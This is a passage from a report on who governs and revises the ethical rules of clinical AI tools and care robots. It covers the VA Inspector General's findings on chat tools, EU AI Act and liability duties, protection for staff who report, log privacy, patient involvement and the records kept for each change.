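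The ethics also differ because donor lungs are scarce. When type O candidates received 58 more lungs in the estimate, other people received 58 fewer, so every revision had identifiable losers. A robot that respects one resident's refusal doesn't usually take anything from another. Its calls do compete for carers' time, but a home can ease that shortage by hiring another carer, and OPTN has no similar way to get more lungs. Arguments about who should come first therefore matter less for the fall rule than for a tool that ranks patients for a nurse's attention.

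Clinical AI tools and robots can also change faster than organ allocation rules. OPTN's score stays fixed between announced changes, and a committee sets the weights for everyone, so it matters less if one member wavers, as people did in the kidney experiments. A vendor can replace the model behind a clinical tool overnight, and a robot may learn from a single carer. The two-week public comment period for lung allocation was unusually short, but two weeks would be a long delay for a prompt that a clinic edits every few days. Clinics could reserve public comment for changes in priorities, such as whose requests a tool answers first, and make routine corrections without it.

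## Who answers for the rules and their revision

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs a national health service for veterans, lets staff use two general-purpose chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, with patients' records. In January 2026, the VA Office of Inspector General warned in its *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* that the health service had no formal way to identify, track or resolve the risks of generative AI. The office said this "precludes a feedback loop" that could make the tools safer. The acting director of a three-person AI institute and the department's chief AI officer were running the work together informally. Their teams had given clinicians the tools without coordinating with the health service's patient safety centre.

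### The Veterans Affairs review

The VA Office of Inspector General published its full findings in June, in *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026). Inspectors read policies, minutes and internal messages, and interviewed leaders of the health service and the technology office. They also used Copilot Chat, one of the tools under review, to go through transcripts and documents, and checked its output against the originals.

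Nobody could tell the inspectors how often clinicians used the tools for patient care. The best evidence was an app that two employees had built for sharing prompts. It held 135 prompts, of which 79 were clinical: 56 for writing notes, 17 for summarising records and 6 for other purposes. The department didn't vet any of them. A prompt can encode ethical choices, since an instruction to summarise a patient's history in five lines affects what the next doctor will miss. When someone rewords a prompt and colleagues copy it, they revise a clinical tool without change control.

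The department was much stricter with Ambient AI Scribe, a trial tool that listens to appointments and drafts notes. It classed the scribe as "high-impact", which meant testing before release, an impact assessment, monitoring, training, human oversight, a route for appeals, and consultation with users and the public. The chat tools had none of these safeguards, although staff used most of the clinical prompts for similar work. Leaders compared the chat tools to a search engine. The inspectors rejected the comparison because a search engine finds existing pages, whereas a chat tool writes new text that can end up in a medical record. They cited research that found a hallucination rate of 1.5 per cent in AI-written clinical notes. If uncorrected, 44 per cent of those hallucinations could have affected diagnosis or treatment.

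The inspectors also searched the service's incident reporting system, which receives about 180,000 reports a year, and found no mention of AI. This is weak evidence that the tools are safe, because the reporting form had no category for AI and patient records don't show which notes a chat tool helped to write. If a summary leaves out an allergy and the patient gets the wrong drug, the safety manager may report a medication error without knowing that AI was involved. The patient safety centre had asked in 2025 for AI to be added to the form's list of causes, but got no formal decision.

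The review doesn't describe any patients harmed by the tools. The inspectors interviewed leaders rather than ward staff, so they learned little about how carefully clinicians check what the tools write. They made three recommendations, and the department replied in May 2026.

| Recommendation | Department's reply |
|---|---|
| Review how staff use the chat tools, then define permitted clinical uses, oversight duties and ways to reduce risk | Agreed in principle. A working group will write guidance on testing, monitoring and staff duties, with penalties for inappropriate use |
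| Evaluate whether the scribe's safeguards should apply to the chat tools | Agreed. The same group will set rules for testing, monitoring and training |
| Add AI risks to existing safety programmes and train staff to report them | Agreed. The patient safety centre has supplied training material and is leading an update of the reporting system |

The target date for all three is April 2027, 15 months after the first warning. The tools are changing faster than that. Neither tool could search the web during the review, but the department has since switched on web search in Copilot Chat.

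### Oversight in other institutions

There is little research on whether other health services do better. The 18 studies in the July 2026 review by El Arab and colleagues came mostly from high-income countries and were weighted towards radiology. One hospital changed the rules for sending images to its software and replaced a model. But hospitals varied greatly in whether they monitored their systems, and the review found almost no trials comparing ways of organising oversight. It excluded government reports, so it would have missed a failure like the one at Veterans Affairs.

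Singapore General Hospital has used a tool since 2023 that predicts which surgical patients are likely to die within 30 days or need more than a day in intensive care. Thai and Lum (2026), in *Adoption and Acceptability of a Machine Learning–Based Risk Assessment Algorithm (CARES-ML)*, interviewed 27 nurses and clinicians who had used it. Instructions on how to respond to a score were unclear, and many saw using the tool as a matter of procedure. The professional hierarchy and uncertainty about roles weakened their sense of responsibility for the tool. A nurse in that position who notices a bad threshold may reasonably assume that a doctor will deal with it, while the doctor assumes that the technology department will.

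Mingels and Penders (2026), in *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, found a related problem when they reanalysed interviews with eight Dutch clinicians and eight AI experts. The participants largely left trust and accountability to institutions, but the clinicians reported little legal or organisational support for dealing with errors. Both studies are small and concern predictive or advisory tools, so they can't show how common the problem is.

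### Dividing the duties

Agyei (2026), in *Beyond the algorithm*, calls such gaps an "accountability vacuum" and distinguishes legal liability, professional accountability, institutional governance and regulatory oversight. The same incident can raise a different question under each. Suppose the fall robot mishears a resident's refusal and calls for help, and a carer hurts the resident while lifting her. A court may ask who should pay, and a professional body may ask whether the carer lifted her properly. The home has to explain why it approved the rule, and the regulator may ask whether the robot should be on sale. The home may be seriously at fault even if the carer did nothing wrong.

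At least five parties may be involved in revising the fall rule. Frontline staff work with the robot, and the home decides how to use it. A vendor sells and maintains it, a developer may have supplied the speech model inside it, and a regulator controls what the vendor may sell. No single law assigns all the duties of revision, but the table shows one way these parties could divide them.

| Duty | Who should have it |
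|---|---|
| Propose a change | Any member of staff, resident or relative, as well as the vendor |
| Approve it | The home's oversight group, which includes a residents' representative |
| Veto it | The vendor, if the robot can't carry out the change safely, or the regulator, if the change needs clearance |
| Halt it | Any carer for one robot, the duty manager for the whole home, and the vendor or regulator for all customers |
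| Tell the person who reported the problem what happened | A named employee of the home, by a set date |
| Tell a harmed resident what happened | The home's manager |
| Compensate the resident | The home first, which can then claim from the vendor if the robot was defective |

Anyone should be able to propose a rule change, because a bad proposal takes only the time needed to reject it. Halting one robot should also be easy, provided the home has decided what happens to residents while the robot is off. A smaller group with clear authority should approve changes, and nobody should be able to approve their own proposal alone. The vendor should be able to veto a change only if the machine can't carry it out safely. If the vendor could also veto a longer wait after a resident refuses because its other customers prefer a short one, it would be deciding how much a resident's refusal counts.

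The duty to reply to the person who reported the problem is easy to neglect because nothing breaks when nobody replies. But a carer who never hears what happened to her report has less reason to file another. She needs a reply even if the home rejects her proposal, and the reason for the rejection may prompt her to add a fact the group missed.

The developer has no row in the table because it usually deals with the vendor rather than the home. But a new version of its speech model could change how the robot classifies a groan, so the home's contract should require the vendor to announce such updates in time for testing. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* recommends that when hospitals buy a system, they settle update policies, access to data and responsibility after an accident. Hospitals have more bargaining power at the time of purchase than after an accident.

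How closely people need to supervise a system depends on what it may do without asking them. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) proposes five levels of authority. At the first, a system only provides information. At the second, it gives advice, as AI Consult does in Kenya. At the third, it prepares an action, such as a drug order, that a person must authorise. At the fourth, it may act within limits without a person authorising each case, and at the fifth, it also adapts how it manages care. A fall robot that calls for help by itself is at the fourth level.

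Liu and Liu assign a level to each action rather than to the whole machine, so a home can withdraw one permission and leave the others in place. If the robot keeps misinterpreting groans, the home could let it keep calling for help but require a carer's confirmation before it stands down, which is often better than switching it off. The scheme is a proposal, and Liu and Liu say researchers still need to test whether people classify systems consistently and whether doing so improves care.

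### Compensation

A hospital or care home is usually liable for its employees' negligence, but when a revised rule leads to an injury, everyone involved may have acted reasonably. The carer reported a real problem, the oversight group considered the evidence, and the vendor's software did what its specification required. A patient who has to prove that someone was negligent may receive no compensation.

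The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive (2024) should make some claims easier. It covers products, including software, put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The directive treats anyone else who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control as its manufacturer, so a home that rewrites the fall rule could become liable for the result. Courts can also order a company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if it refuses, so a company that keeps poor logs may find it harder to defend itself.

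These rules cover physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data. They don't cover the most common wrong that a badly written ethical rule is likely to cause. If the robot repeatedly ignores a competent resident's refusal but never injures him, he has probably suffered no damage that they cover. The home can still apologise, correct the rule and tell him it has done so, much as US hospitals restored waiting time to kidney patients without first establishing whether each had been injured.

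### What the EU AI Act will require

The AI Act divides duties between providers, which develop a system or sell it under their own name, and deployers, which use it. For the fall robot, the vendor would be the provider and the home would be the deployer. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the high-risk duties postponed in July 2026 will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems with purposes the Act lists as high-risk, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The first group includes software for triaging emergency patients. EU medical device law already requires manufacturers to monitor their devices after sale, so a robot that counts as a medical device must be monitored even before August 2028.

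A high-risk system must be able to log events automatically throughout its life. Eduverse's *Requirements for high-risk AI systems*, which reproduces the amended text, shows that these logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The Act lists minimum contents only for certain biometric systems. A fall robot's log therefore need not record the reason for an override, though this is often the most useful entry for anyone revising a rule.

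According to Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Six months may be enough to investigate an accident, but it is too short to detect slow drift. In the example of the home that added seven exceptions over two years, a six-month log would contain only the last one or two, and nobody could replay the falls from the first year. Because six months is only a minimum and the period should suit the system's purpose, the home could justify keeping selected cases for longer.

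**Human oversight.** Providers must design a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, stay alert to automation bias, reject or reverse its actions, and stop it safely. Deployers must give these people the training, authority and support they need. A home would fall short if it gave a night carer a stop button but disciplined her for using it. The Act lets the carer override the robot in a particular case, but not change the rule it follows. Her override can affect the rule only if the home reports it to the vendor and the vendor acts on it, and she has no right to be told the outcome.

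Providers must limit feedback loops as far as possible in systems that keep learning after sale. Those that train models must also check their data for biased outputs that shape later inputs. This second rule would cover a locked model that engineers retrain once a year on records it has influenced. Neither rule fits the two wards with unequal reporting, because the robot there doesn't learn and the bias comes from which reports people choose to file. A provider might still find this bias through its general duty to manage risks, but only if it compares the wards.

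**Monitoring after sale.** *Article 72*, as published by activeMind.legal, requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, including data from deployers. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* proposes that this include how often doctors override the system, how results differ between patient groups, and whether staff use the system as intended. It also recommends that contracts state which party monitors what. Without such a contract, the data may stay with the home, which has nobody to analyse it, and never reach the vendor, which has the expertise.

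A deployer that has reason to think a system presents a risk must tell the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay, and must suspend its use. After a serious incident, the deployer must inform the provider immediately, then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

The Act could also discourage institutions from revising rules themselves. A deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties, including technical documentation and quality management. The same applies to a deployer that gives a general-purpose system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. For example, a European hospital that adopted a shared prompt to triage emergency patients with an ordinary chat tool could become the provider of a high-risk system. This is reasonable because somebody must answer for the new use, but few care homes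 could do the paperwork. A vendor can help by having a range of settings assessed from the start, so that a home can change the waiting time within that range without becoming a provider.

### Guidance for hospitals

The Joint Commission, which accredits many American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, which develops guidance on medical AI, published *Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* in September 2025. The VA Office of Inspector General lists the guidance's seven elements: formal governance, patient privacy and openness, data security, continuing quality monitoring, voluntary and blinded reporting of safety events, assessment of risk and bias, and staff training. The Joint Commission accredits Veterans Affairs hospitals, but the department's chat tools lacked at least the governance, monitoring and AI-specific reporting, although the guidance had been available for months.

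None of the seven elements mentions ethical rules separately. A hospital could set up a committee, monitor accuracy and train its staff without asking who decided how long a refusal should hold. The hospital itself would have to put that question on the committee's agenda.

In England, two NHS standards make named people responsible for the safety of health software. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers and DCB0160 to organisations that use the software. Under these standards, each side appoints a clinical safety officer and keeps a log of hazards. The organisation using the software must reassess safety when it makes a significant change. Care providers in England also have a statutory duty of candour, which requires them to tell patients about certain serious incidents and apologise.

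These arrangements don't always settle what to do when staff and software disagree. *Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps* turned recurring problems from real deployments into a checklist for NHS providers. These included unclear routes for raising a disagreement between a clinician and the AI, and few criteria set in advance for stopping a system. When the researchers applied the checklist to two past deployments, preparations for data protection and purchasing were more complete than those for training staff, testing locally, and monitoring and stopping the system. Two deployments are far too few to describe the NHS as a whole, but the pattern is plausible because a hospital needs purchasing papers to sign a contract but can easily start using a system without a stopping rule.

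Australia relies on existing professional and device rules. Ahpra, which registers health practitioners, stated in 2024 guidance that practitioners remain responsible for safe care whatever technology they use. That makes sense for a doctor who can check a draft note, but it is harder to apply to a nurse who can't change a threshold or see why it was set. A 2023 law also provided for hospitals to report certain harms involving medical devices to the national regulator from March 2026. A general-purpose chat tool may not count as a medical device, so the rule might not cover the kind of use that worried the inspectors in the United States.

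### Local or central control

One VA leader told the inspectors that federal guidance was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". There is a good case for this, because ward staff know which alerts interrupt them and which patients a rule leaves out, and they can fix a prompt the same afternoon. *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Emergency Medicine* recommends that doctors act as frontline monitors, reporting how a tool affects decisions, teamwork and alert fatigue. Requiring national approval for every reworded sentence would stop much of this work or lead staff to hide it.

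But rare faults are hard to see from one ward. Suppose 100 hospitals use the same prompt, and at each one it causes the AI to leave an allergy out of a summary twice a year. Each hospital would see two mistakes that seem unrelated, probably months apart and reported by different people. An office that received all the reports would see 200 cases of the same fault. Small institutions also lack the staff to analyse logs, and El Arab and colleagues found that organisations varied considerably in their capacity to keep monitoring a system.

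Central control has its own risks, because a mistaken revision reaches every hospital at once. The people in charge may also overrule those who know most, as the US transplant board did when it gave distance more weight for lungs. It is probably best to divide control by task. Local staff can propose changes, halt a system and choose settings within an approved range, while a central body sets the limits of that range and collects reports from every hospital. Veterans Affairs gave its hospitals this kind of local freedom but did not collect their reports centrally.

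### Protection for staff who report

The department's plan to penalise inappropriate use of chat tools could make it harder to learn about mistakes. Suppose a nurse notices that a chat tool left an allergy out of a summary she had already pasted into a record. To report this properly, she has to admit that she used the tool and didn't check its output. If she fears a penalty, she may correct the record and say nothing, or file the report without mentioning AI. The next search of the reporting system would find few cases, which might seem reassuring.

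A hospital still needs to be able to discipline someone who knowingly endangers patients. It could promise not to punish honest mistakes that staff report promptly, and reserve penalties for recklessness or concealment. It should also keep override logs out of performance reviews. Penda Health ranked clinicians by red alerts, which gave them a reason to avoid disagreeing with the tool.

Blinded reporting, which the Joint Commission guidance recommends, removes names before others see a report. This protects the nurse who filed it, but it can also prevent the safety team from asking her what happened or telling her the result. American aviation has partly solved this problem by letting pilots report to NASA instead of the regulator that can suspend their licences. NASA's analysts can call the pilot with questions before they remove the name and add the report to a database. A group of care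 homes could pay an outside body to handle reports in the same way.

The AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower law to people who report breaches of the Act. A carer who thinks a legal rule is wrong isn't reporting a breach, so the law may not protect her. Most reports that would improve ethical rules are of this kind, and the people who make them depend on their employer's promises for protection.

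### Who may read the logs

A log detailed enough to explain an override also reveals a great deal about patients and staff. The fall robot may record a resident half-dressed on the floor and show which carer took 12 minutes to arrive. The AI Act requires employers to tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. This is only a duty to inform, so data protection law, employment law and any agreement staff can negotiate determine what managers may do with the log afterwards.

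Removing all the names would protect people but destroy useful evidence, because nobody could then tell whether 20 overrides came from 20 nurses or from one. The home can replace each name with a code and let only the safety team keep the key. On a small ward, staff may still be identifiable because their colleagues know who works which shifts. The team should therefore publish totals rather than individual entries, and combine the totals from several small wards where possible.

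Recordings are more difficult. An engineer who wants to know whether the speech software mistook a quiet refusal for a groan has to hear the voice, because a transcript contains only somebody's interpretation of it. But keeping recordings of every resident's worst moments for years would be hard to defend. A home could delete most recordings after a few months and keep a small sample from residents who agreed in advance. The sample will under-represent people who can't consent, including many with dementia, so a rule that works for the sample may not work for them.

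Some useful information hardly affects privacy. A label showing that a chat tool helped write a note reveals nothing new about the patient, and it would have let the VA inspectors look for errors in labelled notes.

### The patient's part in a revision

An institution can involve patients by telling them that a rule exists, asking for their views, giving them a vote on changing it, or letting each of them choose a setting. The AI Act mostly concerns the first two. Deployers must inform people when a system helps to make decisions about them, and public services must assess the system's effect on fundamental rights, including arrangements for complaints. Both duties apply to the listed high-risk purposes, such as emergency triage, but not to a fall robot that is high-risk only because it is a medical device.

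Residents have a strong claim to help decide the fall rule, not just to be informed about it, because they suffer when either their injuries or their refusals are ignored. A common objection is that residents who join committees are healthier and more confident than the rest. Consulting more widely, through relatives, advocates and short bedside conversations, would address this better than leaving the decision to staff, who are even less like the residents.

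A more serious objection is that a majority of residents could vote for a rule that harms a few. If most want the robot to call after every fall, a resident who values privacy more than safety could no longer refuse. Individual settings avoid this. But a formula that ranks patients for a nurse's attention can't be set separately for each person, so people need a say in it as a group, with some protection for small groups that would always lose the vote.

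A resident who agreed to live with the robot under one rule should be told when that rule changes, and a notice on the board about a software update isn't enough. The home should explain, in words he can follow, that the robot will now call for help if it can't understand his answer, and ask whether his care plan still reflects what he wants.

### A record an outsider can follow

An institution that answers for a rule must be able to explain how the rule came about. Ko (2026), in *From principles to practice*, argues that hospitals should turn general principles into controls that people can observe and audit, including version management and human checks. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* similarly calls for every model update to have version control, criteria set in advance, documented approval and a way to reverse it. These are good requirements for software, but they don't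 cover the moral reasons for a change or who disagreed with it.

The table sets out a minimum record. The example is the change that made the fall robot call for help after an unclear answer.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Exact old and new rule, with the versions of all software involved | From "does not assent" to "clearly refuses"; the version numbers of the speech software and guardrail |
| What prompted the change | One resident with a head injury, found in a random audit of falls; reported by carer 14 |
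| Other explanations checked | The microphone worked, and the robot followed its rule |
| Purpose, and who may lose | Faster help for confused residents; some who mumble a refusal will get unwanted visits |
| Alternatives rejected | Calling after every fall, because it would end the right to refuse |
| Tests and results | Replay of 400 falls: 52 more calls, of which 14 were needed, 12 overrode a clear refusal and 26 were unnecessary |
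| Who decided, and who disagreed | Names and roles of the approvers, any interest they had in the result, and the objections in the objectors' own words |
| Release and stopping rule | One ward first; pause if the robot ignores five of the first 20 clear refusals |
| What happened next | Results after three months, any reversal, and the dates on which the home replied to the carer and told residents |

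Institutions will probably want to leave out the entry on disagreement more than any other, because it could embarrass them in court. It is also the hardest to reconstruct later, since an engineer can recover an old rule from a backup but not an argument made in a meeting two years earlier. If the residents' representative warned that the robot would mishear people with slurred speech, the next reviewer needs to know about the warning, even if it proved wrong.

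People should make each entry when the event happens, and add corrections without deleting the original. Otherwise they may later restate the purpose to fit the results. A clinic that edits a prompt several times a week can't fill in nine entries every time. It could record routine corrections in two lines and complete all nine entries only for changes that affect who gets help, whose refusal counts or how much risk a patient bears. Somebody should occasionally check the short entries, since a change in priorities can look like a routine correction to the person making it.

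A home can test whether its record is complete by giving it to someone who works elsewhere. Without calling the carer, that person should be able to restore the old rule, rerun the replay and explain why the objectors lost.
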